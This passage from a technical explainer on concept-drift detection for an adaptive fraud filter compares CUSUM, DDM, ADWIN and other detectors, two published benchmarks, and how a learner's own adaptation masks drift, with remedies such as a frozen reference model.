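Smaller changes take much longer to detect. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the divergence is only 0.0021, so even a CUSUM designed for that rise would need about 4,400 payments to detect it with γ = 10,000. These counts start only when labels from after the change arrive, so a 30-day wait for labels adds 30 days to every detection delay.

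The calculation also assumes that the normal error rate is exactly 10% and that mistakes are independent. If the rate is really 12%, false alarms will be several times as frequent. Nine mistakes in a row are enough to raise an alarm starting from zero. With independent mistakes and a 10% error rate, such a run would almost never happen, but one honest customer who makes nine unusual purchases in a few minutes could cause it, and the alarm would then indicate an anomaly rather than a drift.

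In practice, nobody knows the new error rate in advance. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that, as γ grows, a single detector can still achieve the shortest possible delay whatever the new distribution is. The result applies to losses within fixed bounds and assumes only that their mean before the change was no higher than some limit. The shortest delay for large γ is again ln γ divided by a divergence, which is the same 0.154 for a limit of 10% and a new error rate of 30%. However, the result describes what happens as γ tends to infinity, so it doesn't show how many extra payments the detector would need at γ = 10,000.

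### Detectors that estimate the normal error rate

Most commonly used detectors estimate the normal error rate from the stream itself. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, adds up the amount by which each loss exceeds the average loss so far, minus a small allowance δ. It raises an alarm when this sum has risen more than λ above its lowest point. With δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% after a long stable period adds about 0.195 to the sum per payment, so the alarm comes after about 260 payments. The operator does not have to specify either error rate but must choose δ and λ, neither of which translates directly into a mean time to a false alarm.

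The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It relies on the idea that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples from an unchanging distribution, so a significant rise suggests a change. After i items, DDM computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation,

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i).

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It then applies two limits:

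- a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min;
- an alarm when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min.

After an alarm, DDM retrains the learner from scratch on only the items that have arrived since the warning. If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false and leaves the learner unchanged.

Suppose the fraud filter has misclassified exactly 10% of 1,000 payments, so that s_min is 0.0095. The warning limit is then 11.9% and the alarm limit 12.8%. If the error rate rises to 30%, the warning comes after about 50 payments and the alarm after about 100. If the rise came after 10,000 stable payments instead, the alarm would take about 310 payments, and after 100,000 it would take about 960. DDM reacts more slowly after a long stable period because it averages over all payments since its last reset.

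Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three learners on eight artificial data sets in which the distribution changed every 1,000 items. Most of the improvements were large. On one data set whose classification rule reversed, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with DDM and 48.9% without it. A perceptron (a simple linear learner) gained little and did slightly worse with DDM on three data sets.

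DDM was also tested on Australian electricity prices, where nobody knows when the distribution changed. A decision tree trained on the data that DDM selected was wrong on 10.4% of the last day's items, against 18.7% for one trained on all the data. But a day has only 48 items, so the difference is five mistakes against nine. The last week is a more informative test because it has 336 items. The error rates for that week were 19.9% and 23.5%, and an exhaustive search for the best stretch of training data reached 19.0%. On census data from a single point in time, DDM never raised an alarm. This is encouraging, but one data set is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

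DDM's limits correspond roughly to confidence levels of 95% and 99%. These levels apply to a single check, but DDM checks after every item, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a long stream can be much higher than 1%. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, note that many existing detectors give the operator no control over the rate of false alarms. Their alternative, often called EWMA, tracks an average of the learner's mistakes, weighted toward recent ones, and keeps the false-alarm rate constant over time. It stores no past items, and the computation per item does not grow as the stream gets longer.

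EDDM, a variant of DDM, measures the distance between successive mistakes. For the fraud filter, the average distance would shrink from 10 payments to about three. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual changes of moderate speed and DDM for sudden ones, but warn that EDDM is sensitive to noise and so more prone to false alarms.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids DDM's problem with long histories. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent losses, tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ items and a newer part of n₁, and compares the two averages. If they differ by at least

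ε = √( (1/(2m)) × ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁,

ADWIN raises an alarm when the averages of the older and newer parts of its data window differ by more than a threshold, and it then drops the older part. The operator chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The threshold formula includes the window length n inside a logarithm to allow for the many places where ADWIN tries splitting the window.

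Take two halves of 1,000 payments each and δ = 0.002. Then m = 500, the logarithm is ln(4,000,000) = 15.2, and ε = √(15.2/1,000) = 0.12. An older half with 10% mistakes and a newer half with 20% would not cause an alarm, but a newer half with 23% would. (A refined version also uses the variance of the losses and can detect smaller gaps when the error rate is low.)

When the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, a gap of 0.20, ADWIN needs by this formula about 225 new payments after 1,000 stable ones and about 215 after 10,000, so a long stable period does not delay detection. CUSUM needed only 60 payments, but it was given both error rates in advance.

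In its usual form, ADWIN raises an alarm when the error falls as well as when it rises. For an adaptive learner, a fall may simply mean that it has learned something. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that only a rise should raise an alarm, because an improvement calls for no action. This makes sense for a monitor meant to protect performance, but one also used to explain what changed may need alarms for both rises and falls.

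### Comparing the inputs

Detectors that work without labels usually apply a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of items could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For each value z, it compares the shares of older and newer items at or below z, and its statistic is the largest difference between those shares. If 60% of last month's payments were for €50 or less but only 45% of this week's are, the statistic for the payment amount is at least 0.15. With 1,000 payments in each set and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold for an alarm is about 0.06, so the test detects a change.

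Testing more features creates more chances of a false alarm. With 428 features, as in the card-fraud data that Dasari used, about 21 would fail a 5% test even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of features. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of tests for changes in data, uses separate feature tests with this correction as its simple baseline. For 428 features and sets of 1,000 payments, the correction raises the limit from 0.06 to about 0.10, so the test misses smaller changes in any single feature.

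Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. If large payments used to come by day and now come by night, the distributions of amounts and times can each stay the same. *Failing Loudly* therefore also uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between joint distributions of all the features.

An analyst can use a permutation test to decide whether such a distance is too large to be due to chance. The analyst pools the two sets, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two new sets, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 random splits, so the lowest false-alarm rate its test can support is about 1%. At that rate, a team that tested fresh data every day would still get a false alarm about every 100 days. The team would need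 a different kind of test to get a guarantee that holds no matter how often it tests.

Teams can also combine the two kinds of detector. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) describes hierarchical detectors, in which one layer issues a warning and another confirms or rejects it. A fraud team could use a test on the inputs as the warning, then check the model's errors once labels arrive. That should reduce false alarms, but if the team checks errors only after a warning, it will miss every real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

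### Correct, repeated and missed alarms

To score a detector, researchers need a stream in which they know when each drift happened and a rule for matching alarms to drifts. The usual rule sets a detection window after each drift, which lasts as long as the maximum acceptable delay. The first alarm in a window is correct, any further alarms in that window are repeated alarms, and alarms outside every window are false. A drift with no alarm in its window counts as a missed alarm. Because a stream has endless moments at which nothing happens, there is no natural count of true negatives, and researchers cannot calculate the ordinary false-positive rate, which depends on that count.

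Several measures build on these counts. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of drifts that the detector catches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use F1 as their main measure. They report delay separately, as a fraction of the maximum acceptable delay, and false alarms per fixed number of items. Iovine and colleagues multiply three quantities into one score:

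M₁ = (share of drifts caught) × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − mean delay / maximum delay).

They leave repeated alarms out of this calculation, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues count each of them as another correct alarm.

Suppose a drift occurs at payment 10,000, the maximum delay is 1,000 payments, and a detector raises alarms at payments 4,000, 10,200, 10,500 and 12,000. Under Cerqueira and colleagues' rule, two alarms are correct and two are false, so precision is 0.50, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Under Iovine and colleagues' rule, one alarm is correct, one is repeated and two are false. Leaving out the repeated alarm, two in three alarms are false. The delay is 200 payments, and M₁ is 1 × 0.33 × 0.80 = 0.27.

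### Fourteen detectors on injected drifts

Cerqueira and colleagues set out to combine realistic data with known drift times. They took seven real data sets of 8,563 to 100,000 items, covering subjects such as electricity prices, weather and forest cover. They shuffled each one to remove any drifts it already contained and then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. For each data set and type of drift they ran 50 trials. They used four types:

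- feature filtering, which drops every item whose value on one feature is above the median;
- feature permutation, which rearranges the columns of the data in a fixed random order;
- class prior drift, which randomly drops items of one class;
- label swap, which gives the items of one class the label of another.

Each type had an abrupt and a gradual version. The learner was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and it received every label immediately. For each data set, the 14 detectors were tuned on the other six, so that no detector's settings were fitted to the data used to test it.

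The average F1 scores for abrupt drifts include the following:

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
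| STUDD (no labels) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD(X) (no labels) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. SEED compares short-term and long-term error statistics, and STEPD tests whether recent accuracy differs from earlier accuracy. Tuning accounted for much of STEPD's success but did not improve SEED's median score.

Even the better scores are low. A detector that raised an alarm every 100 items, regardless of the data, would catch every abrupt drift in these experiments. The detection windows cover about 5.5% of a stream on average, so about 5.5% of its alarms would count as correct and its F1 would be about 0.10. DDM, CUSUM and Page–Hinkley did no better than this on label swaps.

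CUSUM's poor result is consistent with its optimality theorem, because the experiment didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers a CUSUM that uses the true likelihoods, which depend on the error rates before and after the change. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned only an allowance, a threshold and a minimum number of items. The theorem also assumes that the errors have one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, but here the tree kept learning, so its error rate could keep changing.

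The two detectors that don't use labels, ABCD(X) and STUDD, did badly on label changes. ABCD(X) compares only inputs, which a label swap leaves unchanged. It also scored almost zero when part of a class was dropped, which normally changes the mix of inputs, and when items with high values on a feature were dropped, which always does. It detected a rearrangement of all the columns almost perfectly but wasn't sensitive enough for subtler changes. STUDD, which trains a second model to imitate the learner and monitors how well it succeeds, did better than ABCD(X) at detecting dropped items.

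Gradual drifts were harder for most detectors. On gradual label swaps, SEED had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.23, so about three in four of its alarms were false. The results for gradual drift also show a weakness of F1, since a detector can rank highly even when most of its alarms are false. GMA, which is based on a moving average, had the best average rank on gradual feature filtering. It caught every drift, but only 7% of its alarms were correct. DDM's recall was 0.21 on abrupt label swaps and 0.78 on gradual ones, but its precision on gradual swaps was only 0.06. Tuning for F1 probably favoured settings that raise alarms all the time, because the window for detecting a gradual drift covers the whole transition as well as the permitted delay.

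Shuffling makes the drift times certain but removes seasonal patterns and the similarity between neighbouring items. Both can cause false alarms in real streams, so false-alarm rates in live use may well be higher. Immediate labels also make the task easier. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### How the ranking depends on the learner

A detector that tracks errors measures drift only indirectly, through one learner's response to it, and another learner may respond differently. Iovine and colleagues demonstrate this with three detectors and three learners on one artificial stream with gradual drifts. The learners are naive Bayes, a probability model that treats the features as independent within each class; a Hoeffding tree; and a Hoeffding adaptive tree, which can replace parts of itself when the data change.

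They score each pair by dividing the mean time between false alarms by the mean delay and multiplying by the share of drifts caught. Higher scores are better:

| Learner | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM is best with naive Bayes and worst with the Hoeffding tree, mainly because its false alarms rise from one in 238,456 items to one in 1,408. CUSUM is best with both trees.

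The score can mislead. With naive Bayes, DDM scored highest but missed about 70% of the drifts and took an average of 2,689 items to report the rest. ADWIN missed about 40% and took 518 items, with a false alarm every 9,728 items. A fraud team with 1,000 payments a day could probably cope with a false alarm every ten days and would then prefer ADWIN, although its score is only about a third of DDM's. The score is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would have no score. The figures also fit a stream with only nine drifts, in which case each comparison would depend on a handful of detections.

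Cerqueira and colleagues ran a similar check with five learners on the electricity data with label swaps, and concluded that the ranking of detectors was largely the same for each. SEED and STEPD did stay near the top, but some other detectors depended heavily on the learner. Page–Hinkley's F1 rose from 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree to 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble of learners, where only SEED did better, and ADWIN's rose from 0.19 to 0.68. The best detector also differed for several of the learners.

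The jump in Page–Hinkley's score and the range of settings they tried both cast doubt on another of their conclusions, that the detector's poor results reflect fundamental limitations and not bad settings. In the usual implementation, one setting is a fading factor that shrinks the running sum at every step. With a factor of 0.9 and losses between 0 and 1, the sum can never exceed 10, but the lowest alarm threshold they tried was 30. Three of their six fading factors (0.9, 0.8 and 0.5) therefore made an alarm impossible.

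### Ten detectors with a standard observer

To deal with the learner's influence, Iovine and colleagues replace it with a standard learner, which they call an observer. Their observer, Sliding Heatmap, divides the range of each feature into intervals, forming a grid of cells. It counts the classes in each cell over the last W items and predicts the most common class in the cell where a new item falls. If that cell is empty, it uses the neighbouring cells, and if those are empty too, it picks a class at random.

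After an abrupt drift, W new items replace everything this observer had stored. Its error can then fall again whether or not a detector has raised an alarm, so Iovine and colleagues set the maximum delay to W.

The experiments covered ten detectors, all with default settings, on 16 data sets with nine configurations of the observer. The configurations differed in W and in the fineness of the grid. The data sets included the INSECTS streams and artificial streams with known drifts.

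No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the largest share of drifts but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but were slow to detect drift. SEED was quick and its score varied relatively little between configurations, but it raised many false alarms. As in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark, gradual drifts were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones.

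The nine configurations are versions of one observer, so the benchmark doesn't show how the detectors would rank with nine different learners. A larger W also extends the permitted delay, so when a detector's score changes between configurations, the cause may be the observer's errors or the extra time. The standard observer makes the experiment easier to interpret, but a fraud team would still need to find out how its own learner's errors behave.

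### Can the two rankings be compared?

Nine detectors appear in both benchmarks, but their ranks are not directly comparable, because almost every rule differs:

| | Cerqueira and colleagues | Iovine and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Real, shuffled, with one injected drift per trial | INSECTS and artificial streams with known drifts |
| Learner | Hoeffding tree | Sliding Heatmap |
| Detector settings | Tuned on other data sets | Defaults |
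| Repeated alarms | Each counts as correct | Ignored |
| Delay within the window | No effect on F1 | Lowers M₁ |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even on the same alarms. For example, a stream of payments has one drift, and the maximum delay is 1,000 payments. Detector A raises a single alarm, 900 payments after the drift. Detector B first raises a false alarm, then a correct one 100 payments after the drift. A scores higher on F1 (1.00 against 0.67), but B scores higher on M₁ (0.45 against 0.10).

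Agreement between the benchmarks is therefore more informative than disagreement. In both, gradual drift was harder to detect and EWMA did badly. Cerqueira and colleagues ranked EWMA among the lowest detectors, and Iovine and colleagues left it out of some comparisons because it missed so many drifts. The results differ most clearly for Page–Hinkley, which was near the bottom of one benchmark but had competitive M₁ scores in the other, helped by its few false alarms. Differences in the learner, the settings or the scoring rule could each explain this, and the published results don't separate their effects.

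A fraud team can rank detectors more usefully by testing them on its own filter. It can replay old payments in order, introduce changes like those it fears, release each label after its original delay, and let the learner update as it would in service. Before the test, the team should decide how many false alarms a month its analysts can handle and how late an alarm can come and still be useful. It can then choose the detector that catches the most changes within those limits.

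## How a learner's own adaptation hides drift

The CUSUM calculation for the fraud filter assumed that the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and stays there, which is reasonable for a frozen model. But an adaptive filter starts learning the new kind of fraud as soon as the first labels arrive, so its error rate falls again and the detector stops accumulating evidence of the change. Masking occurs when the learner adapts before the monitor has enough evidence to detect the drift. Whether this happens depends on how fast the learner adapts, how large the change is and how much evidence the monitor requires.

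### When the fraud filter recovers too quickly

Suppose that every label arrives at once and that the extra error after the change shrinks exponentially:

extra error after t payments = 0.20 × exp(−t/τ).

The constant τ (tau) measures how long the learner takes to recover, counted in payments. After τ payments, 37% of the extra error is left, and after 3τ payments, 5% is left.

CUSUM adds 1.10 for a mistake and subtracts 0.25 for a right answer. At an error rate of p, the sum therefore changes by an average of 1.35p − 0.25 per payment, which is positive only while p is above 18.6%. This requires an extra error of more than about 0.086. The extra error drops below that level after 0.84τ payments, and the sum then tends to fall. Adding up the average changes until that point gives a peak of about 0.056τ, so the sum reaches the threshold of 9.21 only if τ is more than about 165 payments.

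| τ | Peak of the sum | Extra mistakes in total | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.8 | 10 | None |
| 100 | 5.6 | 20 | None |
| 165 | 9.2 | 33 | Borderline |
| 300 | 16.7 | 60 | After about 75 payments |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 200 | After about 63 payments |

These figures describe the average path, so chance can still affect whether an alarm is triggered. With τ = 100, the standard deviation of the sum near its peak is about 5, so a chance run of mistakes will fairly often push it past the threshold of 9.21. With τ = 200, chance can also keep the sum below the threshold.

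Masking also changes the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting drift. For a frozen filter, raising the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm from 10,000 to 1,000,000 payments delays detection by only about 30 more payments. For an adaptive filter, the higher threshold of 13.82 moves the borderline from τ = 165 to about τ = 248, so a drift with a τ between those values would, on average, cause no alarm instead of a late one.

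### The Blind Spot experiments

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using an Adaptive Random Forest of ten decision trees. The forest adapts in two ways. Each tree keeps updating its leaves (the end points that hold its predictions) as labelled items arrive. Each tree also has an internal ADWIN detector, and when that detector confirms a change, the forest replaces the tree with one it has been training in the background.

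Each item in the main test stream consists of two random numbers, and its label depends on whether their sum exceeds a cut-off. At the change, the cut-off jumps, and a model that still uses the old one is wrong on an extra 2% to 50% of items, depending on the size of the jump. An external CUSUM adds up the forest's mistakes in excess of the normal rate, minus an allowance of 0.01 per item. If the error rate rises by 0.33 and stays there, a CUSUM with a threshold of 50 should raise an alarm after about 156 items.

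It never came. With the forest adapting normally, the monitor detected none of 100 such changes. To find out why, Minato and colleagues replayed the streams from the moment of the change with parts of the adaptation switched off:

| What the forest could do after the change | Changes detected |
| --- | --- |
| Update leaves, but swap no trees | 49 of 100 |
| Update leaves and make the first swap | 18 of 100 |
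| Everything | 0 of 100 |

They also replayed the streams with a completely frozen forest to measure how much extra error each mechanism removed. Leaf updates in the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the removed error and the first swap for only 0.71%, yet allowing that swap cut detection by 31 percentage points. These results are compatible because a frozen forest keeps making extra mistakes indefinitely, so almost any learning removes most of them. Detection depends on a sum crossing a threshold, and when the sum is close to it, a small loss of evidence can prevent the crossing. The paper notes that the shares also depend on the order in which the mechanisms were switched on.

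A larger change can be harder to detect, which is the paradox in the title. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected no changes below 0.11, 92% of those near 0.33 and only 4% of those at 0.50. The evidence peaked at an average of about 33 for changes between 0.19 and 0.25, but only 19 for a change of 0.50. If the forest recovers exponentially, like the fraud filter above, its τ must have fallen by roughly a factor of three or more while the change in error doubled. The error curve could also mislead an analyst. After the largest change, an ordinary sliding-window average rose by about 0.02, although the true error initially jumped by 0.50.

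Minato and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of detection. Suppose the error rate is higher by Δ for W items and then returns to normal. If the sum starts at zero, a CUSUM misses the change with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever its threshold is at least

(Δ − 0.01) × W + √( (W/2) × ln(W/ε) ).

The first term is the average evidence, and the second is an allowance for chance variation. For a rise of 0.20 that lasts 100 items, with ε = 0.05, the terms are 19 and 19.5, so a detector with any threshold above 38.5 will miss at least 95% of such changes.

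Lowering the threshold to 8 let the monitor reliably detect changes above 0.15, but caused far too many false alarms on streams where the forest made some mistakes even before the change. The paper therefore proposes calibrating the threshold by simulating changes of every size the operator cares about, recording the peak evidence for each, and choosing a threshold that 95% of the peaks exceed even for the hardest size. For changes between 0.20 and 0.40, this gave a threshold of about 22, which also met the limit on false alarms. For changes below 0.120, no threshold met both the detection and false-alarm requirements. A frozen learner has no such minimum, since a CUSUM can detect even a lasting rise of 0.02 given a few thousand items. The 0.120 minimum applies to this forest, these streams and this false-alarm limit, so a fraud team would need to work out its own.

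Detectors that compare windows are less vulnerable because they don't need to accumulate a large total. On 1,080 simulated changes in financial data, Page–Hinkley detected none when it monitored the adaptive forest and 932 when it monitored a plain Hoeffding tree. ADWIN, which compares windows, detected 1,063 when it monitored the adaptive forest. This advantage depends on how often ADWIN checks for a change. In River, the Python library used for these experiments, the default is once every 32 items. On the simpler streams, an external ADWIN with that setting missed more than half of the changes above 0.35. When it checked after every item, as the forest's internal detectors did, it missed fewer than 5% of those above 0.30.

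The experiments cover tree ensembles with immediate labels, and most of the changes were abrupt. The figures may not apply to neural networks, which Minato and colleagues leave for later work. A small, independent comparison by Iovine and colleagues also hints that adaptation can hide drift. DDM missed 40% of drifts with a plain tree and 80% with an adaptive one. But CUSUM missed slightly fewer with the adaptive tree (30%, against 40% with the plain one), so adaptation doesn't always make detection worse.

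### False alarms from the learner's own updates

Adaptation can also cause false drift alarms. In the adaptive forest, ordinary noise sometimes sets off an internal detector. The forest then replaces a good tree with a poorly trained one, its errors rise for a while, and the external monitor raises an alarm. Even on unchanging data, the forest replaced a tree about every 170 items.

On an INSECTS stream with a single gradual transition, Page–Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the adaptive forest and 7 when it monitored a plain tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the difference to the swaps. This is plausible, but they only used artificial streams when they tested the effect of switching mechanisms off, so it remains an inference for the INSECTS stream. They also compared the two learners on just one fixed stream, so they could not test the difference for significance.

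Neural networks can cause the same confusion without any swaps. *Adaptive Online Incremental Learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) warns that the loss may cross an alarm threshold while a network is still settling after an update. Its method therefore waits until both the mean and the variance of recent losses are low before testing for drift again. This should prevent many false alarms, but a second real change during the wait will go unreported, and testing will not resume if the learner never settles.

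The fraud data in the Blind Spot paper showed neither failure. On three versions of a public benchmark of fraudulent bank-account applications, the error rate hardly changed at the dates of the supposed drifts, so adaptation had no rise in error to mask. The monitors did badly with both learners, with no F1 score above 0.11.

### Does a masked drift do any harm?

If the purpose of an alarm is to restore accuracy, and the learner has already restored it, a missed alarm seems harmless. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) states that explicit drift detection is not required for the best performance when the aim is to minimise the error rate. Read (2018) goes further in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, arguing that acting on alarms can be harmful. A reset discards what the old model had learned and leaves one trained on few items, whose predictions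 are less stable. Developers compensate with larger ensembles, which need more compute. During a long drift, the alarms and resets also continue. Read prefers gradient updates, which carry existing knowledge over to the new distribution.

The comparison by Gower-Winter and colleagues offers some experimental support for this. The Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest with no drift detector, had a median rank of 3, just behind the Adaptive Random Forest, which has many detectors.

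Masking does little direct harm to the fraud filter as long as labels arrive immediately. At the borderline of τ = 165, the change causes 33 extra mistakes in total, while the filter makes about 100 on a normal day. A team might care a great deal if those 33 were large frauds, but an alarm after 60 payments would not have prevented most of them unless somebody could act within minutes.

If labels arrive 30 days late, however, the filter makes 6,000 extra mistakes before it can begin to recover. Once the new labels start to arrive, it may adapt within 100 payments. A monitor that tests the current model on each newly labelled payment will then record only about 20 extra mistakes and will probably raise no alarm. A monitor that scores the stored predictions, which are the ones customers received, will record a 30% error rate over 30,000 payments, because later learning cannot change those predictions.

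The no-harm argument also relies on an average. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, simulated loan applications and changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen subgroup. In their example, the subgroup made up 2% of the data, and accuracy fell to zero within it but by only about two percentage points overall. They tested four error-based detectors, including DDM and EDDM, with 100 trials for each subgroup size. The detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory for much smaller subgroups.

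The model in that experiment was frozen, so averaging alone hid the drift. With an adaptive learner, averaging and adaptation can both hide drift. Suppose a scam affects all payments, and the filter recovers on each kind of payment after learning from about 100 examples of it. For common kinds, the filter receives that many within hours. For a kind that makes up 2% of payments, it receives 20 a day and takes five days to recover, long after the overall error rate has started to look normal. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) reports that its subgroup-level monitor, DriftInspector, outperformed monitors of the overall error when the drift affected a small subgroup. Checking many subgroups creates more opportunities for false alarms, as checking many input features does.

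Finally, an alarm can prompt somebody to look for the cause. If a software bug sets every country code to zero, an adaptive filter may learn to rely on other features, and its error rate may return almost to normal. But the bug remains, it still affects any other system that reads the field, and its eventual repair will look like new drift. *Learning from Data Streams* explicitly excludes this use of drift detection as an aid to interpretation from its scope. Despite their criticism, Gower-Winter and colleagues write that their findings do not make drift detection pointless.

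So the no-harm argument is a good reason not to reset or retrain a learner that has recovered by itself. It is a much weaker reason not to monitor, because it assumes that labels arrive promptly, that the learner recovers evenly, and that nobody needs to know the cause.

### A frozen model beside the live one

The most direct remedy is a reference model, a frozen copy of the live model that receives the same inputs but whose predictions nobody uses. When the fraudsters change their methods, the reference model's error rate rises to 30% and stays there, so a CUSUM on its errors raises an alarm after about 60 payments, regardless of the live model's τ. The reference model mainly requires extra computing, because both models can use the same labels.

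Comparing the two error rates also helps to separate a change in the world from a failure of the learner:

| Reference model's error | Live model's error | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Stays low or soon recovers | A drift that the learner has absorbed |
| Rises | Rises and stays high | A drift that the learner can't absorb, or items that are harder for any model |
| Stays low | Rises | Damage from the learner's own updates |
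| Stays low | Stays low | No change that affects either model's overall error |

Minato and colleagues also tested a forest without internal detectors or tree swaps. A Page–Hinkley monitor on this forest detected every change of 0.25 or more, and 913 of the 1,080 changes in the financial data. They call the forest static, but Hoeffding trees normally go on learning at their leaves, so it is not strictly frozen. After the largest change, the static forest's accuracy was about 74.5%, against 98.5% for the adaptive forest. This 24-point loss would not affect users if the static forest ran only as a reference model in the background, though the paper did not test this arrangement.

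Earlier systems compare two models to decide which to use. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes Paired Learners, which runs a stable learner alongside a reactive one. If the stable learner often gets items wrong that the reactive one gets right, the system flags drift and replaces the stable learner with the reactive one. In the *LUNAR* (2020) version, the reactive learner represents only a window of recent items. Because both models are compared on the same items, a week of unusually difficult payments raises both error rates but doesn't necessarily give either model an advantage.

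A frozen model can also reveal drifts that leave its error rate unchanged. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor the score vector,

s = gradient of log p(y|x; θ) with respect to θ,

which shows how each parameter would have to move to make the observed outcome more probable. For a well-fitted model, these vectors average zero as long as p(y|x) doesn't change. After a change, the average generally moves away from zero.

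An example is the earlier case where online and shop errors cancel out. Suppose the filter labels every payment genuine, half of all payments are online, and online fraud rises from 5% to 15% while shop fraud falls by as much. In a simple logistic model, the score vector's component for the feature "online" is the outcome (1 for fraud) minus the predicted probability for each online payment, and 0 for each shop payment. Its average rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.05. An alarm on this component also points to online payments as a place to look.

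Zhang and colleagues keep the model fixed so that small and gradual drifts are easier to detect. If the model adapted, its parameters would follow the change and pull the average back toward zero, masking the drift. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to subgroups. They first test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more performance than a set tolerance, then look for a few variables that could explain the decline. Their method compares one model's losses on two sets of data, so applying it to an adaptive system requires a frozen copy of the model.

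### Monitoring the updates or the inputs

A learner that absorbs a drift has to change its parameters, so the updates themselves are evidence. Haug and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*, use this in a detector called ERICS. It treats each parameter as uncertain, with a mean μ and a variance σ². In their example model, the change in one parameter at step t is

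½ × | (σₜ² + (μₜ₋₁ − μₜ)²) / σₜ₋₁² − 1 |.

If the standard deviation stays at 0.05, a shift of 0.005 in the mean gives a result of 0.005, and a shift of 0.05 gives 0.5, a hundred times as much. ERICS averages these values over recent steps and raises an alarm when the average has grown by more than a threshold. After an alarm, it raises the threshold to the size of the change just measured and then gradually lowers it, which gives the learner time to settle.

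This method has the opposite weakness to an error monitor. Fast adaptation makes the signal stronger, but a learner that fails to respond to a drift produces no signal. Haug and Kasneci acknowledge that a drift may go unnoticed if the parameter distribution doesn't change. Their claim that ERICS can in general detect every drift that affects the predictions is too strong, because a stuck learner's predictions can become wrong while its parameters stay the same. ERICS also raised alarms during initial training, and they advise operators to ignore these. A large update may be a repair or a fault, and a team would need a reference model or trusted test items to tell which.

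For the adaptive forest, the closest equivalent is a count of tree swaps. After medium and large changes, the time of the first swap correlated well with when half the extra error had gone (0.73 to 0.78). But the forest swaps a tree about every 170 items even when nothing has changed, so the count would be a noisy alarm.

Monitoring the inputs avoids masking, at least in the short run, because the learner's updates don't change the payments customers make. An input monitor still misses real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so a fraud team should use it for early warnings and rely on a reference model once labels arrive. Recording the size of the updates also helps, mainly because it shows when the learner was adapting and so which periods to investigate.

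### Which model to compare with

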